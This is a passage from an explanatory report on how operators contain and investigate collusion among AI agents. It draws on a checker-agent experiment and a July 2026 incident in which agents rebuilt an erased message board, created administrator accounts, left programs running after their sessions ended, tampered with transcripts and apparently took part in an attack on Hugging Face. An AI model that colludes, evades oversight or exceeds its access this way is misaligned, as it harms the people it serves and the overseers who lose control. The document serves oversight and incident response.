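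An operator should normally both remove the cause of the collusion and clear the agents' memory. The operator may have misidentified the cause, in which case the old memory could keep the collusion going. If it clears the memory but leaves the cause in place, new agents can learn the same behaviour.

Clearing agents' memory to end collusion has to cover everything they can read later. In July 2026, agents rebuilt OpenAI's erased message board within days, and agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. If training has taught a model to collude, clearing its notes will not remove that tendency, and the operator may have to retrain or replace the model.

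### How far the experiment can support this advice

Cahyono tested three fairly small models on one kind of task, checking short Python functions. The study included only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to start might stop more easily. The agents kept complete transcripts of earlier episodes, while many real systems store summaries or look up old notes when they need them.

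In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead, the agents again kept colluding when the reward stopped without notice. But when Cahyono told them about the change, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes (4%), compared with 56% on the programming task. Telling agents that the reward has ended may therefore work in some systems. It takes little effort to try, but an operator should check that it has worked.

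This collusion was also fairly mild. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the required log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no", but none of the colluding agents' 60 answers was false. A coalition trying to deceive its operator could respond very differently to all of these measures. The experiment is good evidence that changing the reward or changing one agent can fail to end collusion, but weaker evidence that a memory wipe or a repair will always succeed.

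### Stopping the agents and saving the records

The operator should stop the agents before investigating, because they can do more harm or alter the evidence while people are working out what happened. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A hospital that stops its agents would also need people ready to take over their work.

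Stopping the agents includes cutting off their accounts and any programs they have left running. METR reported that some of the July 2026 agents set up programs to send information to the message board after their runs had ended. On 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down, but it later found another version and stopped it on 29 July.

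Where possible, the operator should pause agents rather than delete them, since their memory is evidence. It should then copy the records to storage that no agent can reach. OpenAI collected the message board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained access that might have let them edit those contents. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but could not rule it out.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agents' tools, and that investigators have access to the system itself. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning, which may be the best clue to why it acted.

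Investigators should check any record that agents could have written or changed against one they could not. For a purchasing team, that might mean comparing the agents' log with bank statements and the suppliers' own emails. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly through this kind of comparison. Some login credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files matched credentials Hugging Face had already replaced, and the same outside account appeared in both companies' investigations.

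Investigators also need to know how much activity their records are missing. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched its transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated from this that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, though agents had tampered with some of the transcripts.

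### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues divide possible causes into the system's design, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. In Cahyono's game, the reward and the limit on message length led the agents to believe that a summary was enough, and an investigator who stopped at that belief would miss both causes.

The operator can test these explanations on its own agents with Cahyono's method. It would resume saved copies of them in an isolated simulation, change one suspected cause at a time, and see which change ends the collusion. This is another reason to save the agents' memory before clearing it.

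Outside investigators need enough access to run such tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing investigations of the worst ones. Investigators should establish what the agents did, whether they colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's planned fix addresses those causes.

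METR's own investigation of the July 2026 incident had only some of the access it recommends:

| Access METR recommends | What it had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
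| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

For a more thorough investigation, METR also suggests retraining without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR proposes publishing basic facts earlier.

Containing a model can make it harder to investigate. OpenAI encrypted the main model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way again. A company could keep a secured copy that investigators can run isolated from other systems.

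Investigators also need the right to publish what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions. An incident investigation could be redacted in the same way, and readers would then have to trust conclusions they could not check.

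### Testing before a restart

A short test can easily give a false pass. None of Cahyono's pairs colluded in the first episode after a replacement, because the newcomer always began by rejecting. The operator should run many rounds with the normal rewards, plant faulty work, and count each agent's approvals separately. If none of 15 test pairs colludes, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Lowering that limit to under 5% would take about 60 pairs with no collusion.

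Someone needs the authority to refuse a restart. In early July, OpenAI resumed its tests before the managers responsible understood that agents had been communicating through the affected system. The company now plans to specify who can approve a restart, and it decides separately for each type of work.

### Going back over the decisions

Before people make any new decisions, the operator should undo any changes the agents made to its controls. Suppose a purchasing team's agents had raised the threshold for manager approval from $5,000 to $10,000. Even after the company replaced every agent, the manager would still not see orders between those amounts.

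The review of past decisions should start from the earliest sign of collusion, not the day someone noticed it. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents came more than two months after they left their first notes.

The operator should treat an approval from a colluding checker as missing, not as evidence that the work was bad. Reversing every decision the checker approved could do more damage than the collusion did. Instead, a person should look at the original evidence and any options the agents left out, and decide before seeing what the agents recommended.

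Suppose the purchasing agents colluded for 20 working days and handled 200 orders a day. Reviewing all 4,000 orders at 15 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If 240 of them were large or went to new suppliers, the manager could review all of those in 60 hours, then review a random 300 of the rest in 75 hours. If none of the 300 is bad, there are probably fewer than about 38 bad orders among the other 3,760. If six are bad, there are probably about 75, and the manager should widen the review.

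Some decisions can't be reversed, for example once the goods have arrived or the patient has moved. The operator should still tell the people affected, and let whoever was entitled to make the original decision choose what to do next, such as claiming a refund or arranging further care.
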